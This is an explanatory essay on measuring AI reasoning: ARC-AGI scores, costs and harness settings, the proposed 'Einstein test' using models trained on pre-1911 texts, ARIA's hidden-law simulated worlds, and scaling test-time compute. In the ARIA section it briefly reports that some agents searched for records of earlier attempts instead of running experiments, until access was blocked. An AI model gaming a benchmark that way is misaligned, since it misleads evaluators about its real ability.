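The dollar figures are at best a rough guide to compute, because they have changed several times while the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model processed) has not. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 a puzzle for the larger budget and then, in March 2025, possibly $30,000. The present figure uses the price of a later model, o3-pro, which is $80 per million tokens. One line of ARC Prize's table still seems to use an older price. It gives $167 a puzzle for the smaller budget on the 400 public puzzles, but the token count at the o3-pro price gives about $22. Willison,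 in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original total for that run as $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle.

OpenAI had trained this version on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so it was unclear how much the training had affected the score. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and did much worse, scoring 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with a medium amount of reasoning, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

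### Scores and prices since then

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | | $4,560 |
| o3 as released, medium | April 2025 | 53% | under 3% | |
| NVARC, competition winner | 2025 | | 24% | at most $0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | over 90% | over 90% | "negligible" |
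| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | slightly above earlier top models |

The competition figure comes from ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Entrants get a compute budget of $50 for 120 puzzles. NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, used a small model, trained it on extra puzzles the team made up, and trained it further during the test. The newsletter writer Alberto calls that model's cost "negligible" in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The scores for Anthropic's model Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

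In under two years, the cost of achieving the best scores on the first test fell from high to low, and ARC-AGI-2 went from almost unsolved to nearly solved. ARC Prize now plots every score against its cost and says that intelligence includes solving problems with minimal resources. This is closer to the information-and-compute version of the fixed-information view than Chollet's formula was.

### Games without instructions

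In 2019 Chollet suggested a better kind of test, in which the test-taker could ask for more examples and would be scored on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is close to that. It has 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

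The score depends on the number of actions. If people need h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, it gets a credit of

(h / a)²,

with a cap on the extra credit for beating people. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, where the credit has already fallen to 4 per cent. Later levels have more weight.

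Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. The score therefore penalises the player for gathering evidence but not for using compute. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. The score measures something like Chollet's "experience" but not priors. ARC Prize tries to limit priors by keeping most games private and making them unlike the public ones.

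To get the human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, with a soft limit of 20 minutes, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two completed every level. So the claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

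The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, with the higher count used when there are two middle values. People who got stuck are therefore excluded, which makes the baseline harder to beat. The bonus may have made it easier to beat, because it rewarded finishing regardless of the number of moves, though some participants replayed levels to be more efficient. The baseline was stricter at launch, when it was set by the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best model scored below 1 per cent under either definition.

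### Astra's two scores

A harness is the software that shows a model each frame of the game and sends the model's moves back. ARC Prize refused, on good evidence, to count scores from harnesses that people had built for these games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The harness seems to have contained its designers' knowledge of particular games.

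The official harness also had a problem, because it kept what a model chose to write down after each move but discarded its hidden reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with this harness in July 2026. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning between moves and summarise old material instead of losing it (compaction). Its score rose to 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is almost five times 7.8, but OpenAI reported only a tripling, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

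Chollet replied that general settings are fair if any customer can use them and nobody designed them for ARC-AGI-3. He accepted that settings would then differ between companies, as long as each company reported its settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also lets the model use its developer's tools for keeping hidden reasoning and compacting long conversations.

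OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results on the 55 semi-private games, with the total cost of each run, here to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
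| Medium | 38.6% | $48,100 | 98.4% | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,300 | 98.4% | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |

Astra received the same frames and could make the same moves with both harnesses, but only the adapter let it keep using its earlier thinking. With the Standard harness, it kept only its notes after each move. The notes were good, with a shorthand for objects, rules and plans, but Astra had to work out again whatever it had left out. Where Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with memory and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and only its notes.

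The costs are also unexpected. With the adapter, each increase in reasoning effort made the whole run cheaper, presumably because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves, and so fewer calls. With the Standard harness, the pattern is less regular, and low effort did worse than none.

Much of the publicity compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months, which is still a very large increase. The Standard harness is clearly better for comparing models with one another, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment before.

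With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

### Do high scores show efficient inference?

People who doubt the high scores object to the large budgets and to practice on similar puzzles. Dataconomy reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised the budget objection, pointing out that o3 needed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle for its best result. ARC Prize replied at the time that brute force couldn't explain everything, because no amount of extra compute would have given GPT-4 such a score. It also expected the price to fall quickly, which it did, so the budget objection is now weak for the first two tests.

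It applies more strongly to ARC-AGI-3. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each attempt, before bonuses. ARC Prize adds that most of that fee pays for a person's time, and that the electricity for powering a brain through one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. So Astra used less evidence than people but far more money. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists the limits for entrants to this year's competition as one graphics chip and nine hours, with no internet connection, while the companies' models run without a time limit.

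However, a falling price does not prove that a model infers more from the same examples, because the price per puzzle covers only test-time compute. Much of the computation can happen earlier, during training, as it did for the chess network that plays without searching. ARC Prize largely agrees with the complaint about practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. New puzzles would then be so similar to those it had trained on that the model would hardly need to adapt. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not.

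Its main evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are ARC's colour codes, and the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the test. This shows that the model had learned the format. But the puzzles had been public since 2019, so any model trained on the web might have learned the codes, and the codes alone don't solve a puzzle.

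A test of Opus 5 gives more direct evidence. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning ran the model on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games, where it improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When a game used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. One would expect this pattern from a model that had practised on this kind of game, but the result comes from one person's benchmark and doesn't show what Anthropic trained on.

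None of this need matter to someone who only wants the puzzles solved. A system that correctly answers a puzzle it has never seen has shown skill, and the result matters commercially if the answer comes at a price people will pay. Chollet's definition of intelligence, however, concerns how the system will do on the next kind of task, which nobody has prepared it for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether efficiency in acquiring skills covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that this efficiency is one sign of it.

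Astra's result is harder to dismiss than o3's. The games were private and unlike the public ones, and trying moves at random would have ruined the score. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But OpenAI released Astra more than five months after the format became public, and outsiders cannot see how many similar games it had practised on. People also bring experience, since anyone who has played a video game expects the keys to move something. The action count shows that Astra learned these games from less evidence than people did, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge each started with.

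ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, an AI that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It notes that the games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal, unlike most problems in the world. It had said much the same about o3, which still failed some very easy puzzles. ARC Prize also admits it was wrong to predict, before the launch, that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more actions than a person. It now finds that the best models generally play a game about as efficiently as people do once they understand how it works.

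## Language models trained on old texts: the Einstein test

ARC Prize could keep its games secret, but it couldn't control what a model had learned before playing them. Someone who trains a model from scratch can control this by leaving out every text written after a certain date, and can then test whether the model makes a discovery that people made later.

### A library that stops in 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him describing this test. He calls it the Einstein test and says that a system that passed would be AGI. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports his view that current systems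 do not generate hypotheses of that calibre. At the time he expected AGI in five to eight years. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that by August he expected it in two to three years.

Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses a version of the test in which the training text ends in 1901 and the model must produce special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of observers who move at constant velocity. Physicists in 1901 faced an unresolved contradiction, because Newton's mechanics implied that the measured speed of light should depend on the observer's motion, while Maxwell's equations gave it a fixed value. In 1911, by contrast, Newton's law of gravity still agreed with almost every measurement.

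A more detailed version of the test appeared in May 2026, with rules about evidence and hints:

- A committee chooses a past breakthrough that the developers don't know in advance, and compiles what people knew before it.
- The testers tell the system which problems scientists of the time were facing, but try not to point out the clues that later turned out to matter.
- The system can ask for experimental results. The testers supply any that scientists had or could have obtained at the time. If an experiment was not feasible then, the system may design another approach, and the testers have to carry it out.
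- The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

These rules cover starting information, new evidence and permitted actions. They don't specify how much compute is allowed, beyond a recommendation that someone set realistic limits on time and resources. This is a large gap, since Einstein needed eight years.

### What Einstein did with eight years

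Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, follows the historian of physics John Norton and divides Einstein's work into three periods.

The first began in 1907, when Einstein was writing a review of relativity and wanted to extend the theory to accelerated motion. He realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. A physicist inside a box that accelerates through empty space would see objects drop to the floor as they do on Earth. The idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region is called the equivalence principle. By 1912 Einstein had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, in which gravity bends light and slows clocks.

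In the second period, from 1912 to 1913, Einstein realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. Grossmann identified the right measure of curvature and derived from it a quantity very close to the one in the final theory. The new equations had to reproduce Newton's law when gravity is weak and unchanging. Grossmann wrongly concluded that they did not, because he and Einstein had made a mistaken assumption about what an unchanging field looks like. They dropped the idea and published a different set of ten complicated equations.

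Einstein spent most of the third period defending those equations. By the summer of 1915 he knew that they gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not handle rotation, and that his argument for their uniqueness was flawed. In November, with the mathematician David Hilbert working on the same problem, he submitted four papers in four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth gave the final equations:

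R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik.

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it, and κ is a constant.

Hardly any of this depended on new evidence. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades, and Arthur Eddington did not measure the bending of starlight until 1919. The 1913 error is the clearest example, because Einstein and Grossmann needed only a correct calculation to avoid it. A reasoner that checked the same equations without their mistaken assumption could have saved about two years.

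Einstein's path to general relativity supports the scaling view, but he also relied on mathematics that others had worked out long before, which Grossmann showed him. Time alone was not enough either, since many physicists had the same facts and the same eight years and did not produce the theory.

The old evidence was also stronger than it looked. An object has one mass that determines how hard it is to accelerate and another that determines how strongly gravity pulls it. Newton's theory doesn't explain why the two are equal, but Loránd Eötvös had confirmed that they match to about one part in a billion. If their ratio could have been anything from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely, the chance of it being that close to 1 would be about one in a billion, or about 30 bits of surprise. Physicists had in effect avoided this coincidence by adding a short rule to Newton's theory that the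 two masses are always equal, but Einstein thought the equality needed an explanation.

This history makes 1911 an odd cutoff for the test. Einstein published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review, so a complete library up to 1911 would contain it. The model would have to supply the geometry and the field equations but not the idea that started the work, so a 1906 cutoff would make the test much harder.

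### Zahavy's argument about the jump

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity. He thinks they have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack the mechanism for abduction, the step of proposing a new explanation.

Zahavy argues by elimination. Einstein can't have found general relativity by induction, because Newton's predictions were so accurate that a system trained to reduce its errors would have left them almost unchanged. He can't have deduced its axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein made an abductive "jump" by imagining what a body would feel in free fall or in an accelerating box. He calls language models "structurally incapable" of this jump because they have words but no such experience. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in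 which they can act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift to see what happens.

He concedes that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915 could plausibly deduce general relativity, and that current systems could in principle find an error like the one of 1913 by dropping different assumptions in turn. If he is right, extra compute could have shortened the last few years of Einstein's work but not replaced the idea of 1907.

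The paper contains no experiment in which a model tries to make the jump and fails. Zahavy also says that solving the ARC puzzles takes an abductive leap, because they have too few examples for statistics and no stated rules for deduction. Models have since solved more than 90 per cent of the puzzles in the first two sets. So if he is right about what the puzzles require, language models can do some abduction, and his argument applies only to the kind that depends on physical imagination.

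Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, summarise two replies that question whether even general relativity needed that kind:

- Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same field equations by a largely deductive route. He started from special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as the effect of a massless particle. This shows that the theory can be reached without imagining a falling body, but quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, so Feynman began with information that Einstein lacked.
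- Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. The equality of the two kinds of mass may be an example, and a diagram or an equation might be enough to reveal it.

Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate unlimited energy at high frequencies. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

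E = hν,

where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. At high frequencies each unit is so large that heat rarely supplies enough energy for one, and the total stays finite. Nobody needs a body to think of this.

They also claim that Planck had no data pointing towards his idea, but this is doubtful because he found a formula that fitted new measurements from Berlin about two months before he derived it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) classes this early formula with Kepler's laws, as an equation that fitted data without an underlying principle. Although Planck's work is a good counterexample to the claim that discovery requires bodily experience, it is weak support for the idea that discovery can happen without evidence.

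Balani and Panda think a system will abandon a rule only if being wrong has bad physical consequences for it. They cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent on harder causal tasks while its outputs remained almost as certain. That is a weakness, but it doesn't establish their theory, since a program that discards every hypothesis that contradicts the evidence will abandon a bad rule even if its errors have no consequences for it. They also describe a benchmark by Sun and Saparov on which models find good explanations in simple invented worlds and do much worse in complex ones. This gradual decline seems more consistent with limited ability than with a missing mechanism.

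Shalyt and colleagues agree with Zahavy that something is missing, but they do not think it is creativity. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions and predictions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. As of July 2026, they had found AI discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third. Yet they regard AI results on open mathematical problems as creative, and note that novelty is easy to produce when the search space is large enough.

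In their view, the hard part is judging which strange idea deserves years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they judge this, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field, whereas Einstein held on to an unusual idea for years. If this is right, extra time would help a model less than it helped him. He built each step on the last, but a model that returns to the accepted view whenever it meets disagreement would keep starting again.

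Huxiu's article goes further and predicts that a model trained on everything written before 1901 would fail the test, because it would try to repair the old framework without questioning absolute time. That may be true of present models, but the article does not test one.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

Zahavy cites one experiment to support his view. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict planets' positions also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each next position. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

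They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

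That comparison isn't entirely fair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions may not have contained enough information to calculate the force. But this hardly explains why distance was missing from the formulas. Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test in which they trained the network on 100 small sets of made-up data that depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

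In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own label. The network started with no information about which intervals were adjacent. It never fully learned this, and its internal representation of a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud.

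Liu and colleagues replaced the labels with the coordinates themselves and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done. When they also limited the network to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

The reason for the last result is fairly simple. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

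r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees the whole orbit can fit an ellipse and continue it. A network that sees only the last two positions has too little to fit an ellipse, so it has to work out the acceleration.

Building in three simple assumptions therefore achieved more than training on twenty billion tokens. That counts against the idea that more data and training compute will always uncover the underlying law. It also counts against Zahavy's claim that the limit is structural, since Liu and colleagues used the same general type of network. But they already knew that Newton's law depends only on the present state of the planets, so part of the discovery was in their choice of assumptions.

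### Two attempts with historical texts

Shalyt and colleagues mention one recent attempt at Hassabis's test, Machina Mirabilis, which Michael Hla published in April 2026. Hla trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, after filtering out later material. The 1900 cutoff is stricter than Hassabis's because it excludes special relativity and Planck's quanta as well as general relativity. However, Hla used modern models in the later stages of training and to judge the answers, and his prompts stated the contradictory assumptions.

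Hla himself doubted the results, and the design gives reasons for caution. The prompts give a large hint by naming the two assumptions that conflict. If a physicist in 1900 took a thousand assumptions for granted, they would form about half a million pairs, so naming the conflicting pair supplies about 19 bits. In the idealised setting of Achille and Soatto, that could make the search half a million times shorter. The hint covers a step that Huxiu's article treats as one of the hardest, recognising that the fault lies in a basic assumption. The modern models may also have helped. Because they were trained on texts about relativity, they may reward phrases that resemble it while the model of old texts is being trained, and may later find more in a vague answer than a physicist of 1900 would have.

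*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a larger model from the same month, with 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (some later accounts say before 1930). Its training data includes general relativity, so it cannot be used for Hassabis's test, but Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or the 1942 patent for photocopying.

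Talkie has been tested on programming, which was absent from its training texts. Each model in the test saw a few example programs in Python and had 100 attempts at each new problem. Talkie did far worse than a model trained on the modern web, although models trained on old texts slowly improved with more training compute. Talkie's correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For the best one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a very small discovery, but Talkie could not have remembered it from a programming manual.

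The writer Robin Sloan proposed an easier test than Einstein's. In the 1930s, Claude Shannon showed that electric circuits correspond to George Boole's logic, and this correspondence became a basis for digital computers. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, Sloan (2026) asked Talkie whether such a correspondence might exist, and it answered, "I think not." He admits the test was unfair, since Talkie has not learned to reason at length before it answers. But the link could be found with older information, because Peirce described it in a letter in 1886.

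### How later knowledge gets in

Talkie's developers tried to filter out later texts, but some got through. A library scan may have the wrong date, or an old book may have a modern introduction. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of Talkie identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

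Modern models also shaped how Talkie converses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its answers during training, and Claude Opus 4.6 held practice conversations with it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a similar model, TypewriterLM, and describes two ways to look for leaks using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The first counts how many questions the model answers correctly about events after the cutoff. The second measures how many bits the model needs to encode a description of each event, a number that should be higher for events after the cutoff. Neither method can rule out a leak of one particular idea. A footnote saying that gravity is the curvature of space and time would go unnoticed among billions of tokens, but it would contain most of the idea the model is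 supposed to discover on its own.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 would take much less compute than training one on old texts, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the question involves it only indirectly. A model that already knows about relativity can use it to choose the right line of reasoning without mentioning it.

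### Fewer texts also mean a weaker model

If a model trained on texts with no leaks still failed, the failure might mean that language models cannot make such discoveries, or only that this model was too weak. Limiting the texts limits both what the model knows and how well anyone can train it to reason.

Levine and colleagues measured part of this effect by training a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and training compute, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and arithmetic, which suggests old texts can teach some basic skills.

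Part of the remaining gap probably comes from poor scans. In controlled experiments, training on conventional software's transcriptions of old texts was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer AI transcription makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Errors are likely to do more damage in equations than in ordinary prose, since one wrong symbol can change an equation's meaning.

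Language is a further problem for the Einstein test. Talkie's library is mainly English, but Einstein's 1907 review was in German, and the standard account of the mathematics he needed, by Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita, was in French. A model trained on English books up to 1911 would have much less relevant information than Einstein did.

Hla's 22 billion tokens are about a twelfth of Talkie's 260 billion. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. An earlier cutoff would leave less text. Since no capable model with a clean 1911 cutoff exists, the failures so far are little evidence for or against Zahavy's argument.

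Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving an old-text model and its modern twin the same problems, chosen so that modern knowledge does not help. If the twin also failed, the size or the training would be the more likely cause of the failure. Developers could also train an old-text model to reason using mathematics problems and a proof checker. That might improve its deduction without teaching it any later physics, although the choice of problems could give hints.

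### Invented worlds with hidden laws

Shalyt and colleagues suggest another way to avoid the problem, by putting a modern model in an artificial world whose laws nobody has written about. Developers can then use the strongest model they have. In June 2026 the British research funding agency ARIA published a benchmark of this kind, described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026).

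ARIA built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, and between three and six instruments for acting on the world or measuring it. The solver is Albert, a group of AI agents that all use the same language model. The first agent makes initial observations. The second proposes hypotheses and experiments, the third chooses which to pursue, and the fourth carries out the chosen experiment. A fifth summarises the records when they get too long. The loop continues until the third agent submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

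The results varied a great deal from world to world:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | all 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Causal relationships | all but one | all |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

Some rules in the last three worlds were too hard for every model. ARIA found a large improvement across models released over about six months, but its June results don't include the later models that did best on ARC-AGI-3.

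ARIA scores models generously, keeping the best of three runs in each world. A model that found every rule in half of its runs would get a perfect score about 88 per cent of the time. Wrong rules are not penalised, so a theory can include extra guesses, but a partly correct rule earns no credit. In early trials, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, and ARIA had to block access to those records.

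Albert's problem also differs from Einstein's because Albert can collect new evidence whenever a hypothesis needs testing, and the number of experiments doesn't affect its score. Einstein had to choose between theories using evidence that was mostly decades old. In a second ARIA benchmark, agents mix 40 compounds to make the best material they can, and each experiment lowers their score. In 50 runs of each set-up, letting the agents write their own programs or remember successful strategies improved results surprisingly little, and sometimes led to long periods of debugging.

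ARIA keeps the rules of its worlds secret so that they do not end up in training data. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the missing rules require a new concept, as general relativity did, or only more careful measurement of a familiar kind of relationship.

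## Language models given longer to think

A language model working on a mathematics problem has only what it learned in training and the text of the question. Unlike the agents in ARIA's simulated worlds, it can't run experiments. Researchers can keep the training and the question the same and change only how much the model writes before it answers, so these models give a fairly clean test of the scaling view.

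A model writes one token at a time, and each token takes about two operations per parameter, or about 140 billion operations for a model with 70 billion parameters. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a one-word answer, it uses about 10,000 times as much compute as it would by replying immediately.

### Four ways to spend more compute

- In a longer chain of reasoning, the model does its serial thinking in writing. This helps only if the model can build on its earlier steps and notice when one is wrong.
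- In many samples with a vote, the model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the most common answer wins. The right answer has to be more common than any single wrong one.
- In many samples with a verifier, only one sample has to be right, but something has to recognise it. A proof checker does this almost perfectly. A reward model, which is a network trained to score answers, is much less reliable.
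- In tree search, the model proposes several possible next steps, a scoring network rates each unfinished solution, and the model continues only the best ones. The scoring network has to be able to judge a partial solution, as AlphaGo Zero's network judged positions in the middle of a game.

### What a hundred tries can do

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

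1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try has a probability p = 0.02 of success, the chance that all k = 100 tries fail is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 87 per cent. It takes 35 tries to reach a 50 per cent chance of at least one success, and 228 to reach 99 per cent.

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of tries. Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) came close to this case in *Large Language Monkeys*, where they let models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times. The Pythia family of models solved none of the programming problems from a collection called CodeContests, perhaps because they had seen little code in training. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so p was probably not exactly zero. But 10,000 failures in a row suggest that it was below about 3 in 10,000 for each problem, though not how far below.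 Like Vinge's dog, these models seem to have lacked something that more time could not realistically supply.

The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, but a model that misreads a question once will probably misread it again. An average success rate over many problems can hide this. Suppose a model gets 4 per cent of its answers right on half the problems and none on the rest, for an average of 2 per cent. With a hundred tries at each problem, it will solve only 49 per cent of them. The effect can be much larger in practice. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved about 0.02 per cent of the CodeContests problems with one try. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 86 per cent with 10,000 tries, but Brown and colleagues measured 7.1 per cent.

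Without a verifier, the right answer may also lose the vote. If a model gives the right answer 2 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. The model produced at least one right answer to 82.9 per cent of the problems in 100 tries each, and to 98.4 per cent in 10,000. But when they used votes or a reward model to pick the final answer, the share of problems answered correctly rose over the same range by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

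A verifier that makes occasional mistakes becomes less useful as right answers become rarer. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If each try has a 2 per cent chance of being right, a hundred tries produce about two right answers and one wrong answer that passes. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, ten thousand tries produce about one right answer and a hundred wrong ones that pass. Even software tests can be unreliable. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source software, 11.3 per cent of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the collection listed as correct.

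### The results of 2024

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. The company had trained the model to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, solved 12 per cent of the problems, and o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83 per cent with a vote among 64 attempts, and to 93 per cent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. The gain from 12 to 74 per cent combines the effects of new training and longer thinking. The later gains came from giving the same model more attempts, though the gain to 93 per cent also needed the scoring function.

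A month earlier, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues compared several methods on 500 MATH problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 model. They chose mathematics because they expected extra thinking to help most when a model already had the necessary knowledge. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 tries.

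One method was beam search, a kind of tree search. In one version, a scoring network rated a set of possible first steps, and the search kept the best quarter. The model then wrote four continuations of each, and the process repeated for up to 40 rounds. With a small compute budget, this beat writing the same number of complete solutions and choosing the best. With a large budget, it often did worse because it found solutions that the scoring network wrongly rated highly. Some ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. A search that looked further ahead before rating each step generally did worst for the same compute.

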